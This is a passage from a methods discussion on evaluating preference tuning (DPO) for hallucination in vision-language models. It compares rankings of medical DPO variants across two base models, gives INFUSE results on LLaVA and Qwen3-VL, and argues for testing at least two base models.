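The way POVID generates these answers may be responsible. At each position, the VLM sees the noisy image and the correct answer up to that point, then predicts one token. It can therefore change part of a phrase and leave the rest, which sometimes produces nonsense. The model would rarely write such text, so training against it teaches little. Amirloo and colleagues also found it hard to choose one noise level for every image. They used the published code's default of 500 noise steps, which Zhou and colleagues had developed on LLaVA-1.5. The reversal could come from the new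 base model, a noise level that doesn't suit it, or the smaller dataset.

### Ranking nine medical variants on two models

The medical benchmark by Kim and colleagues lets readers compare a whole ranking across two base models. The table ranks the benchmark's nine DPO variants by accuracy on questions about medical images. Tied variants share the average of their ranks.

| Variant | Rank on LLaVA-Med | Rank on HuatuoGPT-Vision |
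|---|---|---|
| Text-Hallu + NLL | 1 | 6 |
| mDPO | 2 | 8 |
| Text-Hallu | 3 | 1 |
| Image-ROI | 4 | 3.5 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | 5 | 3.5 |
| MMedPO | 6 | 5 |
| Image-Noise | 7 | 9 |
| IRPO | 8.5 | 2 |
| Text-Noise | 8.5 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for a variant's two ranks, and 5 as the average rank, it is

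$$r_s = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-5)(b_i-5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-5)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-5)^2}} = \frac{1}{59.5} \approx 0.02$$

A variant's rank on one model barely predicted its rank on the other. A group that tested only LLaVA-Med would have ranked mDPO second and IRPO joint last, but on HuatuoGPT-Vision, IRPO came second and mDPO eighth.

With only nine variants, however, the estimate is very imprecise. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.65 to 0.67, so a fairly strong relation in either direction remains possible. Removing one variant can also change the correlation, to 0.25 without IRPO or −0.19 without Image-Noise.

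Many of the variants are less than a point apart in accuracy, so noise also tends to hide agreement between models. Given the uncertainty estimated earlier for these question sets, the expected correlation between two models with identical true rankings of the variants is only about 0.7 to 0.9. Differences between training runs would lower it further.

The data changed along with the base model, because the instructions came from each model's own training data and several variants use answers the model generated itself. The low correlation could therefore reflect the data as well as the models. The benchmark gives a reason to test a second base model, but it does not show how often rankings change.

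### LLaVA-1.5 or a newer model

The main reason to keep LLaVA-1.5-7B as a base model is that many groups have released tuned versions of it, so researchers can compare a new method with several of these checkpoints without retraining them. Its training data is also well documented, so they can check whether that data already includes the chosen answers in a preference dataset.

Comparing those checkpoints fairly still depends on re-evaluating them. Yang and colleagues tested the released POVID model and found hallucinations in 50.7% of its Object HalBench responses. The table by Yu, Xu and colleagues lists 36.7% for POVID on the same base model.

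The argument for using newer base models is that LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and a fix for its errors may not matter to anyone choosing a model today. Sarker and colleagues applied INFUSE to three base models, including the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Each table cell gives the scores before and after tuning.

| Base model | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
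| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 → 28.2 | 51.0 → 61.1 | 46.3 → 5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.6 → 24.3 | 61.0 → 68.1 | 14.1 → 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 26.5 → 13.0 | 62.3 → 67.4 | 11.1 → 4.1 |

A newer base model can still leave room for improvement. Qwen3-VL starts with the lowest hallucination rates, but tuning it with INFUSE reduced hallucinating responses on AMBER by 51%. The older LLaVA-1.5 would have been a poor guide to the size of that gain, since its reduction was only 23%. On Object HalBench, the reduction was larger for LLaVA-1.5 (89%) than for Qwen3-VL (63%), although the starting score for LLaVA-1.5 is the doubtful one discussed earlier.

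Sarker and colleagues re-ran DPO and CHiP only on LLaVA-1.6, so these results don't show whether INFUSE would still beat its competitors on Qwen3-VL. Because CHiP took little time to train on LLaVA-1.6, running both methods on Qwen3-VL would probably have been practical.

Old preference data is also more off-policy for newer models. INFUSE's training examples came from RLHF-V, and a current model might write a better answer than the stored "chosen" one. The data may still be useful, since LLaVA-1.5's answers worked well as chosen answers for the stronger LLaVA-1.6, but its usefulness has to be tested.

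### A rule for choosing at least two

A reasonable minimum is LLaVA-1.5-7B and one recent model with a different language model and image encoder, such as Qwen3-VL-8B. Using LLaVA-1.5 allows comparison with existing checkpoints, and using the newer model helps test whether the results still apply. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 should count as one choice because they share an image encoder and an SFT mixture. OPA-DPO and the December 2025 study used only these two versions.

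Researchers should choose the models before they see any results, and at least one should have had no part in writing or labelling the preference data. They can then measure how well the data suits each model by computing

$$a(y) = \frac{1}{L}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

for the chosen answers, the rejected answers and a sample of the model's own answers, where $L$ is the number of tokens. In the earlier example, the average is −2 for the off-policy answers and −0.5 for the model's own, a gap of 1.5 nats per token. This needs no training. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so dividing by the number of characters is safer when comparing gaps between them.

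If the gap is much larger for one model, researchers can keep the stored pairs or generate new ones. Reusing the stored pairs on both models shows whether a method works with downloadable data. Generating new pairs for each model by the same procedure shows whether the whole recipe transfers, but the data then changes with the base model, as it did in the medical benchmark. A group with the compute for extra runs could do both on the newer model, which would separate the effect of the base model from the effect of where the data came from.

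Agreement between two base models is still limited evidence. If two methods are equally good and the results are independent, the new one will lead on both models a quarter of the time by chance, and on three models an eighth of the time. The lead on each model should therefore also exceed the measurement error. If each method leads on a different base model, researchers should report the results separately, because an average could hide the reversal and make the methods look tied.
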